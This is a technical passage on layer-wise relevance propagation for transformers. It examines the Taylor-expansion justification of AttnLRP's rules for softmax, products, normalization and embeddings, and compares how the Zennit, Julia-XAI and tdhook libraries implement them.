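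f(x) = Σ_i J_i x_i + b̃

Here J_i is the slope with respect to input i at the reference point. The term b̃ contains the value at the reference point, the constant terms and the approximation error, and Achtibat and colleagues treat it like a bias. The rule assigns a fraction J_i x_i / f(x) of the relevance to input i and the rest to b̃, without using the input domain.

They assume that x̃ is constant, but in several of their rules x̃ is x itself, which changes with the input. Sixt and Landgraf's objection to moving roots therefore applies here too.

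#### Softmax

Softmax has no root, since its outputs are always positive. Even if all N scores are zero, each output is 1/N. Expanding at x gives the rule

R_i(in) = x_i · (R_i − s_i · Σ_k R_k)

where s_i is the i-th output and R_k is the relevance of output k. For scores of (2, 0), the outputs are about (0.881, 0.119). If all the relevance, 1, is on the first output, the first score receives 2 · (1 − 0.881) = 0.238 and the second receives nothing. The other 0.762 goes to b̃.

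The term b̃ can absorb more than the total relevance, although Achtibat and colleagues describe it as absorbing a portion. If the relevance of 1 is on the second output instead of the first, the first score receives 2 · (0 − 0.881) = −1.762, so b̃ absorbs 2.762. The division of relevance also depends on the zero point of the scores, which is arbitrary. Raising both scores by 1 leaves the attention weights unchanged, but when the relevance is on the first output, it changes the scores' relevances from (0.238, 0) to (0.358, −0.119).

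#### Products and normalization

Attention multiplies each weight by a value. For a weight of 0.5 and a value of 4, the product is 2. The product function has a root at (0, 0), but both slopes are zero there, so an expansion at that root assigns no relevance to either factor. Expanding at the actual input x = (0.5, 4) assigns 2 to each factor. This totals 4, twice the output, so b̃ = −2. Achtibat and colleagues remove b̃ or spread it evenly, so each factor receives half the relevance. They show that Shapley values with a baseline of zero give the same equal split, which is a better argument for the split than the Taylor expansion.

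Layer normalization divides by the standard deviation of the features. Making all the features ten times larger hardly changes the result, so the first-order terms of an expansion at x nearly cancel, and b̃ would receive almost all the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues therefore expand at zero and leave out b̃, which passes each feature's relevance straight through. But the standard deviation at zero is zero, and only a small constant, often 10⁻⁶ inside a square root, prevents a division by zero. With a variance of 1, the first-order term at zero is about 1,000 times the true output, an error hidden by leaving out b̃. The rule in effect treats the divisor as constant, as DTD's original bypass does.

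The pass-through rule gives all the relevance of an activation function such as GELU to its single input. A first-order Taylor expansion would give less. GELU has a root at zero, where its slope is ½, so at a pre-activation of 2 the expansion around that root accounts for only 1 of an output of 1.95. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) also uses the pass-through rule and notes that early transformer versions of LRP sent no relevance through these functions.

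#### How well the rules work

Achtibat and colleagues tested explanations by replacing parts of the input in order of relevance, once starting with the most relevant and once with the least. They scored each method by the area between the two resulting curves of the model's confidence, where a larger area is better. CP-LRP, an earlier method, does not pass relevance back through softmax and treats the divisors in normalization as constants.

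| Method | Vision transformer, ImageNet | LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews | LLaMa 2-7b, Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| Attention rollout weighted by gradients | 2.60 | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP with the ε-rule | 2.53 | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| CP-LRP with the γ-rule | 6.06 | not tested | not tested |
| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 2.50 | 10.93 |

On images, most of the improvement over the original CP-LRP comes from the γ rule in the linear layers, and the new attention rules add only 0.13. They matter more for language models, where AttnLRP uses the ε-rule for linear layers. On Mixtral 8x7b, which has additional softmax functions that route tokens to different subnetworks, the most relevant token was part of the correct answer in 96 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent for CP-LRP. These results are good reasons to use AttnLRP, but they can't confirm the Taylor argument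 behind it because they only test rankings.

Deletion tests and LRP also measure different things. Deleting either factor of the product 0.5 · 4 removes the whole output of 2, while LRP assigns each factor a relevance of 1. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) discusses the disagreement between LRP and deleting one input at a time.

Newer work often uses LRP without reference to roots. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) applies LRP to the graph of elementary operations that software records for computing gradients, so the method doesn't depend on a particular architecture. Each operation still needs a rule, and automating the traversal doesn't justify the choice of rule.

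*Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) computes relevance by multiplying each input by a modified gradient. It uses the average absolute relevance over many examples as a proxy for the average squared gradient. The two can rank variables differently unless the variables have comparable scales, because changing a variable's units changes its squared gradient but not its relevance. The w² rule differs from the z-rule in the same way.

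### Do word embeddings have an input domain?

A language model looks up each token in a table of vectors, called embeddings, so its allowed inputs form a finite set of points. None of DTD's three domains matches this set. The domain of nonnegative vectors doesn't fit because embeddings have negative components. A box around all the embeddings would contain the set, as would the space of all real vectors, but almost all the points in either domain correspond to no token.

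The test for admissible roots also fails, because it requires a convex domain and the segment between two embeddings passes through points that aren't embeddings. Suppose "good" has the embedding (1, 1) and "bad" has (−1, 0), and a neuron with weights (1, 1) and no bias outputs 2 for "good". Moving from "good" toward "bad" gives a root at (−1/3, 1/3), which isn't the embedding of either word. The resulting relevances are (1.33, 0.67), while the z-rule gives (1, 1).

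The choice of root may not matter for a heatmap over words, because people usually add up the relevances of a token's components, and both divisions sum to 2. Any conservative rule gives the same total for a token as long as the layer processes each token separately. The choice begins to matter where a neuron or an attention layer combines several tokens.

The first layer may also receive each token's position, for example as a second vector added to the embedding. A program that displays only the word's relevance leaves out any relevance assigned to the position. The subtitle of *Revisiting LRP* (2025) calls positional attribution "the missing ingredient" for explaining transformers.

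### How software implements the rules

Zennit implements the three rules as separate classes, WSquare, ZPlus and ZBox. Each adds a small stabilizing number, 10⁻⁶ by default, to the denominator. ZPlus is the version that splits by contribution. None of the three sets the bias to zero by default, but users can do so with the zero_params option.

Zennit's *Writing Custom Rules* also shows how to write a simpler z⁺ rule for networks with nonnegative activations. This rule clips negative weights to zero and removes the bias. If a neuron's bias is positive, the resulting relevances differ from those of a version that keeps the bias, so naming the z⁺ rule does not fully specify the method.

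Julia-XAI's *Developer Documentation*, written for a Julia library, gives a general formula that includes the bias in the denominator and applies the same function to it as to the weights. This makes sense for the z⁺ rule, where clipping negative biases to zero gives the extra neuron in deep Taylor decomposition (DTD).

The derivation of the w² rule gives no basis for assigning relevance to the bias. The library tdhook, which adapts code from Zennit and the AttnLRP software, squares the bias along with the weights, so even a negative bias receives relevance. The example neuron loses almost no relevance this way, because its squared bias is 0.01 and its squared weights sum to 6. With normalized pixels, however, the squared bias is 0.757 and the squared weights sum to 0.315, so the inputs would receive a total relevance of only 0.176 from an output of 0.6.

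For z^B, the effect depends on how a program calculates the denominator. If it runs the layer on the image and on each set of bounds, as in DTD's three matrix products, and splits the bias along with the weights, the bias terms cancel (b_j − b_j⁺ − b_j⁻ = 0). The inputs then receive all the relevance, unlike in DTD's repair.

Zennit also differs from DTD in max-pooling, where it passes all the relevance to the largest activation instead of dividing it in proportion to the activations. The EpsilonGammaBox preset in its guide uses z^B for the first layer but the γ- and ε-rules above it. Users who want DTD's original combination of z^B and z⁺ can build it from the separate rules.

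tdhook includes a check that raises an error if the relevance entering a layer differs from the relevance leaving it. A correctly programmed z⁺ rule fails this check whenever a positive bias absorbs relevance, while a rule that leaves out the bias passes even if its root has negative activations.
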